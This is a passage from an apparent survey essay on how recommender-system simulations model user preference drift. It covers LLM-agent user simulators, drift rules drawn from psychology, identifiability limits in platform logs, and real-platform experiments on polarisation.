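KuaiSim and SARDINE are for researchers who cannot experiment on a live platform. KuaiSim simulates several kinds of response, such as likes and forwards, and whether users return after leaving. *Value Function Decomposition in Markov Recommendation Process* (2025) largely follows KuaiSim's set-up. It trains a neural network on real logs to predict a user's responses from their history. Each simulated user starts with a real history, to which each new slate and response is added. A separate rule ends the session when the user's patience runs out.

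This replaces an explicit drift rule with a pattern the network learns from the logs. The logs may not show whether a video created an interest or revealed an existing one, and a new recommender would have different effects in each case.

The survey *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) compares simulators partly by whether researchers can control drift. Some recent simulators, including the one in *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026), simulate users with language models.

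Google's two kits show little sign of maintenance. According to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, as of October 2025 RecSim's code had last changed in January 2022. The catalogue gives April 2022 for RecSim NG. RecSim's installation notes (Google Research, 2019) specify TensorFlow 1.15, the last 1.x release of Google's machine learning library. Researchers nevertheless kept using RecSim's environments. For example, *FedSlate* (2024) tested a new recommender in the chocolate and kale environment.

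## Language models in the role of users

In most of the environments described so far, a simulated user consists of a few numbers and equations. Since 2023, researchers have also used language models, the systems behind chatbots, to simulate the user. A prompt describes a person and lists the recommended items, and the program treats the model's reply as that person's choice.

### Choice and drift rules in words

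*Mirroring Users* (2025) gives the general form for simulating a user with a language model. The program builds a prompt from the user's memory $M$, which holds a profile and past interactions, and the list of items $L$. The language model then assigns each item $a_i$ a probability $P(a_i \mid M, L)$, which replaces the choice model. The simulation stores no preference vector. The user's preferences are whatever choices the text in $M$ leads the model to make, so the drift rule is any step that changes this text.

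*On Generative Agents in Recommendation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents Agent4Rec, an early example with 1,000 simulated users, or agents, all running on gpt-3.5-turbo. Each agent represents a real person from a data set of film, game or book ratings. Its profile combines a summary of the person's tastes, which a language model writes from 25 items in their history, with measures of how active, conformist and varied the person was. In the film version, the agent sees four films per page, decides which to watch and rates them, then leaves or turns to the next page. Its memory stores what it saw and its simulated emotions. In a periodic reflection step, the language model is prompted to assess the agent's satisfaction and fatigue.

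Reflection can therefore make an agent leave, but it does not change the tastes stored in its profile. Zhang and colleagues ran four rounds with a matrix factorisation recommender. They used a different quarter of the films in each round and retrained the recommender between rounds. The recommendations covered fewer and fewer genres, and the top genre's share grew, while the stored tastes stayed fixed, as in the simulation by Chaney and colleagues.

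### Responding to the content itself

The main argument for using language models as simulated users is that they can respond to an item's content. In the news environment of Krueger and colleagues, all articles of one type are interchangeable, whereas a language model can distinguish between two articles on the same topic.

*SimTok* (Sukiennik, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a short-video platform with 20 agents. In each round, matrix factorisation picked five videos per agent from a real catalogue of over 4,000. One agent started with an interest in history and watched a video about Soviet leaders, but skipped the next history video because it was not about them. Another agent, whose profile described someone willing to pay 2,000 to 3,000 yuan, skipped a video about digital products because the title suggested a cheap phone. A simulation that used a single number for an agent's interest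 in each broad category would not have captured either distinction.

These examples are limited evidence. The agents saw titles, tags and categories instead of the videos. The same model generated their stated reasons, which may not be what determined their choices. A real viewer's interest might not narrow after a single video.

### A feedback loop with thousands of agents

*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* lets each simulated user's stored profile change. Its simulation, RecLoop, has 4,905 agents shopping for office products and 19,412 shopping for toys, all running on the language model Qwen3-8B. A language model writes each agent's first profile from a real Amazon customer's purchases and reviews. In each of 15 cycles, the recommender shows every agent five items, the agent picks one or declines, and the recommender retrains. Every five cycles, a reflection step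 summarises each agent's whole history and updates its profile, keeping the original as a fixed reference.

The study compares two kinds of recommender. SASRec and Mamba4Rec give each item its own identifier and score the items directly. TIGER and OneRec are generative models, which represent an item as a short sequence of codes, from coarse to fine, and produce a recommendation one code at a time. The table shows how much different users' lists overlapped at the end, measured by the Jaccard index, and how unequally the recommendations were spread over the toys.

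| Recommender | Final overlap, office products | Final overlap, toys | Gini for toys, first to last cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 to 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 to 0.760 |
| TIGER | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 to 0.970 |
| OneRec | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 to 0.916 |

The paper concludes that generative recommenders generally narrow recommendations less. The office results support this, but on toys OneRec ended with the highest overlap, and both generative recommenders concentrated on few items from the start. The variety of categories shown to each user fell in most cases. The exception was OneRec on toys, where variety at the finest category level stayed about 1.5 times as high as in the first cycle.

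The generative recommenders also came to rely on fewer of their internal codes. On office products, the ten most common first codes accounted for 27 per cent of TIGER's recommendations in the first cycle and 87 per cent in the last. Larger models kept more of their codes in use. After 15 cycles on toys, the largest OneRec model used 233 of the 256 codes at the finest level, compared with 70 for the smallest.

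The study ran each configuration once, with the language model set to give deterministic answers, so it cannot show how much the results vary by chance. It also did not calibrate the agents against real interactions, and according to the paper, the results should be treated only as comparisons between recommenders. All the measures describe the lists the recommender produced before the agents chose, so they do not show whether the agents' preferences changed.

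### Results that change with the prompt

*Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the agents' instructions matter. The study used Qwen2.5-14B to run the same 200 agents twice with each of six recommenders, for eight rounds each time. In one version, the prompt told agents to broaden their horizons and watch some items outside their tastes. In the other, it told them to rely heavily on the recommender. The study also set the agents' activity and diversity traits to the highest level in the first version and the lowest in the second.

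In one comparison on film data, changing a few sentences of instruction and two trait settings affected the variety of recommendations more than replacing one recommender (LightGCN) with another (TiCoSeRec). Such changes can therefore matter more than the choice of recommender, which the simulation is supposed to test.

Feng and colleagues measure filter bubbles by dividing the number of categories shown to the exploring agents by the number shown to the reliant ones, and treat a low ratio as a severe bubble. They report a trade-off between this ratio and a recommender's accuracy, and find that adding a few random items does little to help. The second result may come from how the ratio is defined. If explorers see ten categories and reliant users see five, the ratio is 2. Showing everyone two more categories through random items lowers it to 12/7, or about 1.7, so the bubble appears worse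 although everyone sees more variety.

In SimTok, the variety of videos also depended on how the prompt described the agents' motives. Variety fell sharply and then partly recovered when the prompt gave agents a reason for using the platform, such as entertainment or seeking information, but it fell and stayed low when the prompt instead gave them scores on five personality traits.

### A minimal social platform

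In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) asked whether the problems of social media arise without an elaborate ranking algorithm. Each of their 500 agents has a profile drawn from a US election survey, including party, ideology, age and religion, which a language model expanded into a biography. At each of 10,000 steps, one agent sees ten posts, five from accounts it follows and five popular ones from other accounts. It may write a post about a news item, repost something or follow someone. The main results come from five runs with GPT-4o-mini, and two other language models produced the same overall patterns.

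The agents mostly followed members of their own party. Larooij and Törnberg measure this with the E–I index, which subtracts the share of links within a group from the share between groups. The average was −0.84, which means 92 per cent of links were within a party. Attention was very unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. More partisan agents had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, and in one of the five runs it was 0.01.

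Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these patterns can arise without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimisation. However, half of the basic feed consists of posts chosen for their popularity. Their chronological version is the better test because it shows the most recent posts from other accounts instead. The Gini coefficient for followers fell to 0.51 in this version, so popularity ranking caused much of the inequality. Partisan separation did not fall, and the link between extremity and influence grew stronger. Of the six changes they tried, favouring constructive posts reduced separation the most, but only to −0.74.

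The agents' political preferences cannot change in any lasting way, because the published procedure has no step that rewrites an agent's biography, party or ideology. Recent posts enter the prompts and may affect what an agent does next, but the study measures who follows and reposts whom, not attitudes. The separation therefore comes from agents with fixed politics sorting themselves, much like the residents in Schelling's model, and is not evidence that a feed makes anyone more partisan.

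The prompts may also exaggerate the sorting. An agent whose biography states its party may follow that party more consistently than a real supporter, because real people do not read a description of themselves before every decision. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that language models may have social biases, and they present their findings as a starting point for further research.

### Tests against human choices

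Zhang and colleagues tested whether Agent4Rec's agents could recognise items that the real person had chosen but that were not used to build the agent's profile. Each agent judged 20 items. When the items were films and the person had chosen ten of them, the agents were right 69 per cent of the time. When the person had chosen only two, accuracy was 62 per cent, although rejecting every film would have been right 90 per cent of the time. The share of films picked by the agents that the person had also chosen fell from 69 to 21 per cent.

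These figures imply that the agents picked about eleven films in the first case and still about nine in the second. In a feedback loop, agents like these would give positive feedback even to poor recommendations, and retraining would reinforce those recommendations. Zhang and colleagues reply that a working recommender shows more suitable items than the hardest version of this test. The agents liked 46 per cent of the films that matrix factorisation recommended, but that figure comes from the agents' own ratings. The agents also gave very few low ratings, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the language model's prior knowledge of films, which lets the agents avoid bad ones.

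Later studies use more demanding comparisons. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* places agents in a realistic daily context, compares them with held-out ratings, real web-shopping actions and past A/B tests of food recommendations, and reports a closer match with human preferences. *Mirroring Users* trains the language model further on real users' feedback so that its choices match theirs.

*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) simulates 13,835 agents for 20 steps to test three ways of increasing engagement with verified news, and compares one of them with a similar experiment on people. That intervention, adding news posts to the feed, had an effect in the same direction as in the human experiment and of similar size after adjusting for the amount of news added. Moving news higher in the feed had the largest simulated effect, but the human comparison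 did not cover it.

The choice of language model can also affect results. *SimRec* (2026), which trains a recommender on conversations with simulated shoppers, tried three models as the shopper. Replacing Qwen3.6-Plus with Kimi-K2.6 lowered the accuracy of the recommender's first suggestion by 1.66 percentage points, while GLM-5.1 improved all three performance measures. The comparison does not show which model behaves most like a real shopper.

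### How models respond to repetition

*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) bears more directly on drift because it studies how repeated exposure affects a simulated user. It tests for the illusory truth effect, on which Krueger and colleagues based their interest rule. Bouleimen and colleagues had four language models scroll through five short feeds, each containing the same statement. Each model then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The table shows the average rating of repeated statements minus that of new ones, based on about 336,000 ratings.

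| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues consider Gemma the closest match to the human effect, because repetition raised its truth ratings more than its other ratings. Repetition raised all of Qwen's ratings, which looks more like a general effect of familiarity.

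The interest ratings matter most for a drift rule. Repetition raised Qwen's interest ratings and lowered GPT-5-nano's, so changing the model could turn a simulation of growing attachment into one of boredom. Gemma's truth ratings rose by almost a full point while its interest ratings hardly changed, which casts doubt on Krueger and colleagues' assumption that belief leads to interest. RecLoop used other Qwen models, as did Feng and colleagues, and these may respond differently from the one tested here.

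The surrounding posts also affected the ratings. Differences between feeds accounted for 25 per cent of the variation, about as much as differences between the statements. Bouleimen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Geng and colleagues in which GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7 per cent after ten rounds of discussion. GPT-5-nano's insensitivity to repetition therefore does not show that such agents' views stay stable when their prompts fill up with arguments.

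### Why realistic choices do not guarantee realistic drift

Suppose two simulated users both choose topic A over topic B 55 per cent of the time, as a real person does. The first has a fixed persona, and the second follows the drift rule from the two-topic example. Both would get the same result on a test of their next choice, but after ten items about A, the first user's interest in A is still 0.55 while the second's has risen to 0.84.

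In tests on held-out choices, the agent usually receives a real person's history and predicts what that person chose. In a long simulation, the history increasingly consists of the agent's own earlier choices from what the recommender showed it. An agent that does well on the tests can still change too much, too little or in the wrong direction during a long simulation.

A fixed persona can make an agent too stable. RecLoop prompts the model to act "strictly" according to its profile and to make decisions consistent with its persona and previous interactions. This instruction serves as a drift rule that favours continuity. At the other extreme, an agent with no memory between sessions cannot develop a lasting interest. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) contrasts such agents with people, whose interests drift over weeks or months.

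An agent's preferences can change simply because of how the program records and reuses its past choices. Suppose an agent likes pens and notebooks equally, but the recommender shows it only pens. After five cycles, its memory contains five pens, so the instruction to stay consistent with past choices now favours pens. A reflection step that prompts the model to state what the user "consistently" prefers may then add a liking for pens to the profile, even though the agent chose pens only because it was shown nothing else. A person in the same position might come to like pens, get tired of them or start looking for notebooks elsewhere.

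A direct test would show people and their simulated counterparts the same sequence of items, and ask both to choose from the same fixed list before and after the sequence. Checking simulated users against held-out ratings, shopping sessions or news engagement does not provide that comparison.

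## Which assumptions produce the results

Few researchers have checked their drift rules against real people, so it matters how much each result depends on the rule. In the two-topic example, always showing the user her favourite topic raised her interest in A from 0.55 to 0.84 in ten steps, because seeing a topic made her keener on it. Suppose instead that she tires of what she sees, so that at each step her interest in the topic shown falls by a tenth and her interest in the other rises by the same amount.

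The recommender first shows A, and the user's interest in A falls to 0.495. B is now her favourite, so the recommender shows B, and her interest in A recovers to about 0.55. The recommender keeps switching, and her interest in A eventually alternates between about 0.53 and 0.47. Her expected number of clicks in ten steps is 5.3 instead of 7.1. The induced shift after ten steps, measured against random recommendations, is about 0.02 instead of 0.33, although the recommender follows the same policy in both versions.

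### The environments compared

The last column of the table gives the assumption without which each result disappears or changes direction.

| Environment | What can change | Drift rule | Choice model | Horizon | Baseline | Main result | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues (2019) | Interest in each item | Clicks add interest, misses subtract it | Clicks rise with interest | Short | Starting interests | Interests grow without limit | Liking always feeds on itself |
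| Kalimeris and colleagues (2021) | Tastes | Tastes stay slightly more extreme than the estimate | Like or dislike | Short | Starting estimate | Tastes become extreme | Tastes follow the recommender's estimate |
| Dean and Morgenstern (2022) | Direction of preferences | Towards liked items, away from disliked ones | Response equals affinity | Fixed policies | Starting preferences | Any mildly liked item ends up earning nearly full reward | No boredom |
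| Lin and colleagues (2024) | Users and creators | As above, and creators follow their audiences | None; random matching | Short | Starting population | One cluster or two opposite ones | Every creator can reach every user |
| Chaney and colleagues (2017) | Training data | None | Known utility and list position | Short, retrained | Ideal recommender | Similar users become more alike | List position affects choice; for two algorithms, also how users are paired |
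| Barlacchi and colleagues (2026) | Habits and bestsellers | None for taste | Recommender's list, or habit and popularity | Short, retrained | Zero adoption | More individual variety at higher adoption | Comparison across adoption rates, not over time |
| Krueger and colleagues (2020) | Interests and mix of visitors | Topics shown gain interest | Clicks follow interests | Short, plus selection | Same training without selection | Selection speeds up both changes | Visits start evenly spread; interests change slowly |
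| Farquhar and colleagues (2022) | As above | As above | As above, for the topic shown | Short, plus selection | Ordinary selection | Removing the incentive reduces drift | Interests and loyalty are separable |
| Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) | Click probabilities | Opposing posts raise clicks on own side | Stored probabilities | Long | Training without drift | Recommender polarises users, then serves their side | Polarised users click more |
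| Carroll and colleagues (2022) | Preference angle | Towards preferences that seem easy to satisfy | Logit; reliability varies with taste | Both | Initial preferences; random recommender | Planning moves users to easily satisfied tastes | Some tastes bring more reward |
| Mladenov and colleagues (2019) | Satisfaction | Kale raises it, chocolate lowers it | None | Both | Short-sighted recommender | Planning raises satisfaction | Engagement depends enough on satisfaction |
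| Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) | Topic interests | Likes and dislikes mostly strengthen | Interest in topic | Both | Short-sighted recommender | Planning raises engagement and quality | Better items leave more time |
| Larooij and Törnberg (2025) | Who follows whom | None for politics | Language model | None | Chronological feed | Users separate by party | Agents keep to the party in their prompt |

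Researchers found some of these dependences by rerunning simulations with different assumptions. Winecoff and colleagues changed how users are paired in Chaney and colleagues' simulation, and Sparr built a political environment in which extreme users click no more than moderates. Most of the other dependences follow from the models' equations. The entry for Larooij and Törnberg is a judgement about how the language model responds to its prompt.

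Long-horizon training harms users in two of these environments and helps them in another. In the two harmful cases, later engagement rises when users' political views harden or their tastes become easier to satisfy, while in the third it rises when users are more satisfied. The recommender learns to produce whichever change the builder has connected to its reward.

### Drift rules taken from psychology

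Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, propose taking drift rules from effects that psychologists have already documented, and then checking in simulation whether the rules lead to believable behaviour. They write three effects as changes in a user's preferences $u_t$ after she sees item $x_t$, with $\gamma$ setting the speed:

$$\text{Mere exposure:}\quad u_{t+1} = u_t + \gamma\,(x_t - u_t)$$

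$$\text{Operant conditioning:}\quad u_{t+1} = u_t + \gamma\,|s_t|\,\big(\mathrm{sgn}(s_t)\,x_t - u_t\big)$$

$$\text{Hedonic adaptation:}\quad u_{t+1} = u_t + \gamma\,(\bar u - u_t)$$

Under mere exposure, people come to like what they see often. Preferences move a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards each item, whether or not the user liked it. The original two-topic rule is this update with $\gamma = 0.1$.

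Operant conditioning makes the change depend on surprise, $s_t$, which compares the user's rating of an item with a weighted average of her past ratings. If that average is 0.5 and she rates this item 0.8, the surprise is $\arctan(0.3)$, or about 0.29, and with $\gamma = 0.1$ she moves 2.9 per cent of the way towards the item. A rating of 0.2 would move her the same fraction of the way towards its opposite. This example follows the paper's text rather than its published formula, which subtracts in the other order and would draw people towards items that disappoint them.

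Hedonic adaptation returns the user to a fixed baseline $\bar u$, and its equation doesn't contain the recommended item. If her baseline in the two-topic example were 0.55, no recommender could move her from it under adaptation alone. If mere exposure and adaptation were equally strong, showing A forever would take her interest to 0.775 instead of 1.

Curmei and colleagues ran these rules with several recommenders. Under mere exposure, a recommender that always picked the top-scoring item drew the user's preferences towards that item. When the recommender chose more randomly but still favoured high-scoring items, the user's preferences moved around the catalogue.

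Under operant conditioning, the user alternated between enthusiasm and boredom. A good item raised her expectations until it no longer surprised her, and then a slightly poor experience pushed her preferences towards the item's opposite. Because her preferences were close to the item and far from its opposite, a small disappointment could undo the effect of many pleasant surprises.

Psychological evidence supports preference drift both toward and away from things people have already seen. In an experiment cited by Curmei and colleagues, each extra exposure to pictures of fictitious products raised attractiveness ratings by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In a different experiment, three 15-second viewings of a painting reduced people's happiness with it by about 12 points out of 100. Both experiments measured stated liking after brief exposure, so neither shows how fast preferences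 change over months of using a feed.

Curmei and colleagues use their method to criticise earlier models. They consider it implausible that interest can grow without limit, as it does in Jiang and colleagues' model, and prove that any mixture of their own three rules keeps preferences within bounds. They also object that Carroll and colleagues did not discuss whether the theory of chosen preferences applies to recommendation. But they did not test their own rules on platform data, so the rules may have the wrong mathematical form even if the effects behind them are real. The literature they reviewed contains no evidence of the cycles that their operant conditioning rule predicts.

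Curmei and colleagues' last experiment concerns how to judge a recommender. For users with fixed tastes, one family of policies gives the best possible trade-off between engagement and variety. Under mere exposure, a recommender that offered only items in the direction the user's tastes were already moving beat that family on both measures. It achieved more variety by pushing the user through the catalogue faster. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether anyone objects to users being pushed, which neither measure captures.

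### Why logs may not reveal the drift rule

Platform logs might seem able to settle which drift rule is right. But a click depends on what the person wants, what she notices and how she chooses, and different combinations can produce the same clicks. *Adversarial Counterfactual Learning and Evaluation for Recommender System* (2020) describes a common model in which the probability of a click is the chance of exposure multiplied by the chance that the item is relevant. Suppose a user's click rate on a topic rises from 0.30 to 0.45:

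- Her taste changed: $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.30$ became $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$.
- Her exposure changed: $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.30$ became $0.75 \times 0.6 = 0.45$.

A platform can record what it showed a user, but not always what the user noticed. The model also assumes that relevance doesn't depend on exposure once the recorded features are known, which is rarely true, according to the paper. If exposure changes taste, the assumption is likely to fail, because a recommender that showed a user a topic yesterday will probably show it again today.

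The choice model creates another ambiguity, because only the product of $\beta$ and the item's value affects choice in the conditional logit. A user who values one item 1 point more than another picks it 73 per cent of the time if $\beta = 1$, and so does a user who values it 0.5 points more if $\beta = 2$. No number of clicks can show whether a user has come to want the item more or has become more reliable at picking it. Carroll and colleagues avoid this by giving every preference vector the same length and assuming that the choice model is known. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) makes the general point that behaviour does not reveal what people want without assumptions about how they decide.

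Differences between people can also look like drift. Suppose half of users click on A 80 per cent of the time, the other half click on it 20 per cent of the time, and nobody's preferences change. Across all users, someone who has just clicked on A has a 68 per cent chance of clicking on it next time, compared with 32 per cent for someone who hasn't. An analyst who ignored the two groups would conclude that clicking on A makes people like it. Economists call a real effect of past choices on later ones "state dependence", and *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (2026) treats separating this effect from lasting differences in taste as the central difficulty.

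Following the same people over time helps, but may not be enough. If tastes are stable and each choice is independent, the order of choices should not matter, so the sequence A, A, B should be as common as B, A, A. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) notes that when a test of this kind fails, the cause could be state dependence, tastes that change for other reasons, or chance influences that last for several choices.

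Variation in what people see makes some of these problems solvable. *Identifiability Matters* (2023) shows that relevance can be recovered from clicks only if the data connect the different conditions under which items are shown. For example, if one set of items always appears at the top of the page and another at the bottom, nobody can separate the items' appeal from the effect of position. Random placement provides the missing comparisons, though often only for part of the data. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) notes that KuaiRand, a data set of short-video viewing, includes randomly inserted videos, but users' viewing histories still come from the ordinary recommended feed.

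Even when recommendations are random, an analyst who looks only at averages can fail to identify the drift rule. In the two-topic example, the user's expected interest in A after ten steps of random recommendations is 0.52 whether exposure raises or lowers her interest. The rules differ in how she responds to each recommendation. After she first sees A, her interest in it is 0.595 under the original rule and 0.495 under the satiation rule. To tell the rules apart, the platform would therefore have to randomise what she sees and then compare her later choices from the same slate.

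### What the environments leave out

In most of these environments, users see only what the recommender shows them. Chaney (2021), in *Recommendation System Simulations*, argues that leaving out searches, friends and other sources exaggerates the recommender's influence. She cites an observational study estimating that at least 75 per cent of product browsing on Amazon would probably happen without recommendations.

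Content from other sources can greatly reduce drift. Suppose the recommender in the original two-topic example always shows A but supplies only a quarter of what the user sees, and the rest is an even mixture of A and B. After ten items, her expected interest in A is 0.60, compared with 0.84 when the recommender supplies everything. But if her friends also send her mostly A, they will reinforce the drift.

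*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) illustrates how incomplete one log can be. Of 11,440 news clicks that could be compared with a recommendation list from the same day, only 11.29 per cent were on articles in the user's list. The articles most often recommended to other people that day would have matched 9.52 per cent of the clicks. The log covered only one of the routes by which readers reached the news, so the low match with users' own lists does not mean that recommendations had little effect.

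In some models, users can also resist or steer the recommender. *Algorithmic Drift* (2024) gives simulated users some resistance to the recommender and some inertia in following its suggestions. In *What do you want to want?* (2022), a thesis that uses the T-RECS library, users can tell the recommender how they would like their preferences to change. In that simulation, the feedback moved preferences in the intended direction, but it made recommendations less accurate and users much more alike.

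In many environments users also cannot leave, though in Sparr's they can. *Decoupled Recommender Systems* (2025) introduces SMORES, an environment in which users choose between several recommenders and occasionally reconsider. A recommender can lose users to a competitor, so a policy that works well when users cannot leave may not work well when they can switch.

Most environments also keep the supply of items fixed, so they miss the polarisation that Lin and colleagues found when creators adapt.

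### Criticism of the method

Winecoff and colleagues argue that simulations of recommenders resemble laboratory experiments and should meet similar standards. They compare four studies of filter bubbles. Two, including the one by Chaney and colleagues, attribute the narrowing of consumption to the feedback loop. The other two, by Jiang and colleagues and by Aridor, Goncalves and Sikdar, attribute it to users. In Aridor and colleagues' model, users who get no recommendations narrow their own consumption, partly because they avoid risk, and recommendations can prevent this.

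The different assumptions about users might explain the disagreement, but the studies also define narrowing differently. Aridor and colleagues mainly measure how far a user moves between one item and the next, while Chaney and colleagues measure the overlap between two users. When Aridor and colleagues also measured overlap between users, they too found that recommendations increased it. Winecoff and colleagues therefore recommend that every study report a few shared measures alongside its own. They also call for open code, because replicating two well-described simulations took them months of trial and error.

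Chaney focuses on choice models, the rules by which simulated users pick items. Some papers omit the exact rule, although a small change in it can greatly alter the results. She suggests borrowing established models from economics and marketing, such as satisficing, in which a person takes the first item that is good enough. Suppose a list contains an item worth 0.6 followed by one worth 0.9. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.5 takes the first, while someone who compares both takes the second. The recommender sets the order of the list, so it has much more influence over the satisficer.

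Chaney also questions comparisons with an ideal recommender that knows everyone's true tastes, though her earlier study made such a comparison. No company could deploy that recommender, so she would prefer to compare options that a platform has, such as retraining more or less often.

Defenders of simple models reply that realism isn't always the aim, and point to Schelling's model of segregation. *Studying the societal impact of recommender systems using simulation*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, adds that simulations can follow an interaction for any length of time, while a measurement at a single moment shows little about how an effect builds up.

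A toy environment can also refute a claim that something is impossible or inevitable, since one counterexample is enough. Evans and Kasirzadeh's learner refutes the claim that a recommender must observe people's opinions to exploit changes in them. The satiation example refutes the claim that a recommender which always shows a person's favourite must narrow their tastes. These counterexamples don't need realistic numbers, but they don't show how common the effects are. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) makes a similar point about testing recommenders, that simulation can catch many problems before deployment but good performance in simulation doesn't establish that a recommender will do well on a real platform.

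This defence works only if the simple model isolates what it is meant to isolate. The news environment of Krueger and colleagues did not fully do this.

### Sensitivity tests and reporting

Researchers can find out which assumptions matter by varying them. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) runs several choice models side by side. Some users always take the top item, some choose at random, some favour higher positions, and others prefer items with a particular attribute, to a degree the researcher can adjust.

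In *From Monolith to Mosaic*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025) tested 14 versions of such choice models against the behaviour of 2,461 users of the film-rating site MovieLens. They simulated two years of choices under five recommenders and compared the results with the films those users rated in the same period. No version came closest to the real mix of genres for more than 25.8 per cent of users.

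The ranking depended on the measure. With three of the five recommenders, a different model most often reproduced the actual films, and that model was most often the worst match on genres. Even so, it reproduced at least one film in no more than about 4 per cent of the 30-day periods.

The genre result may partly reflect how often simulated users choose films. Each user's profile combines real ratings from before the simulation with the simulated choices, so a model that adds few films keeps the profile close to the real one. The formula of the model that did best on genres has users pick about one film every three months, whereas the real users rated about two a month.

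Ungruh and colleagues then gave each user the model that had suited that person best. This raised the average genre match only slightly, from 0.873 to 0.878 in the best case, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They used the same two years of ratings to choose each user's model and to make the comparison, so the gain on new data could be smaller. They tested only choice models. A similar test of drift rules would need evidence of how people's preferences changed.

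*Autonomous Information Seeking* proposes that researchers report separately whether a simulator improves a recommender and whether its users behave like real ones. A recommender can score well by exploiting a flaw in the simulation. For long-term environments, the survey recommends reporting preference drift, novelty decay, variety, user retention, and each content provider's exposure. It also recommends that researchers state the conditions under which their simulator is valid.

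*Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026) finds that documentation in reproducibility research has improved since the field's main conference introduced a reproducibility track in 2020, but that this research still relies on a limited set of data sets, algorithms and evaluation methods.

A more specific example is STRESS-DES, a checklist used in health research for reporting simulations of processes such as patients moving through a hospital. *On the reproducibility of discrete-event simulation studies in health research* (2025) applied it to eight published studies, which met between 61 and 92 per cent of the criteria. The researchers used complete lists of input parameters to find and correct errors in the code. A similar list for the news environment might have exposed the conflict between its published click rule and its reported accuracy.

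## What experiments on real platforms say about the assumptions

Most of the environments assume that content changes what people want, and many also assume that the recommender decides most of what people consume. The more worrying results depend on a third assumption, that platforms train recommenders on rewards summed over long periods. Experiments and audits on real platforms provide evidence on the first two assumptions, and company papers provide evidence on the third.

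### Whether exposure changes what people want

Simulations often compute a user's clicks, political attitudes and tastes from the same few numbers. In Evans and Kasirzadeh's environment, for example, a user whose politics harden clicks more often on her own side's posts by definition. Real people's attitudes and clicks need not change together, so it matters which of them an experiment measured. Experiments can measure attitudes with surveys and behaviour, such as clicks and follows, with logs. Taste, or what a user would choose from a fixed set of items, is harder to measure because a feed that changes her taste also changes what she can choose from.

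In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a YouTube-like website whose recommendations they controlled. Participants started with a video on gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more, each from a list of four. On a slanted list, three of the four videos took the same side as the one just watched, while a balanced list had two from each side.

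The slanted lists changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than liberals with balanced lists did, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Their attitudes changed little. Across the three studies, the only significant effects on policy attitudes, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.03 for conservatives and 0.05 for moderates who began with a conservative video, both in the same study. In a fourth study, which showed participants fixed sequences of videos, sequences that grew more extreme had no more effect than those that did not.

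Liu and colleagues came close to testing whether watching a video changes taste. They randomly started moderates on either a liberal or a conservative video. The first video made a large difference to what people then chose from slanted lists, but no detectable difference when everyone had two liberal and two conservative options. The change in viewing therefore seems to have come from the options offered rather than from a change in taste, at least after a single video.

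The treatment was weak, however. For someone choosing at random, the slanted lists would replace, on average, only about half a video out of four with one from the starting side. Under the original two-topic drift rule, in which each item closes a tenth of the gap, that would change a person's interest by about 0.04. The three studies could reliably detect attitude effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so they might just have detected attitudes changing as fast as interest does in that rule, but they would have missed a change a tenth as fast.

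*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to find posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and a browser extension to move them up or down in participants' X feeds. According to the preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a week with these posts moved down made participants 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and a week with more of them made participants 2.5 degrees colder. Participants' anger and sadness also changed while they were scrolling, but there was no detectable change in the survey afterwards.

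Neither change had a significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X. Evans and Kasirzadeh assume that polarised users click more. The differences in likes and reposts were in the direction that assumption predicts, but too small for an experiment of this size to distinguish from chance.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. Some favoured posts that might appeal across political divides, and one added news from reliable sources. Together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation, or hostility between supporters of opposing parties, by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how people felt about their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Daily use rose by 0.32 minutes on X but fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on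 Reddit, so less polarisation did not consistently mean less engagement.

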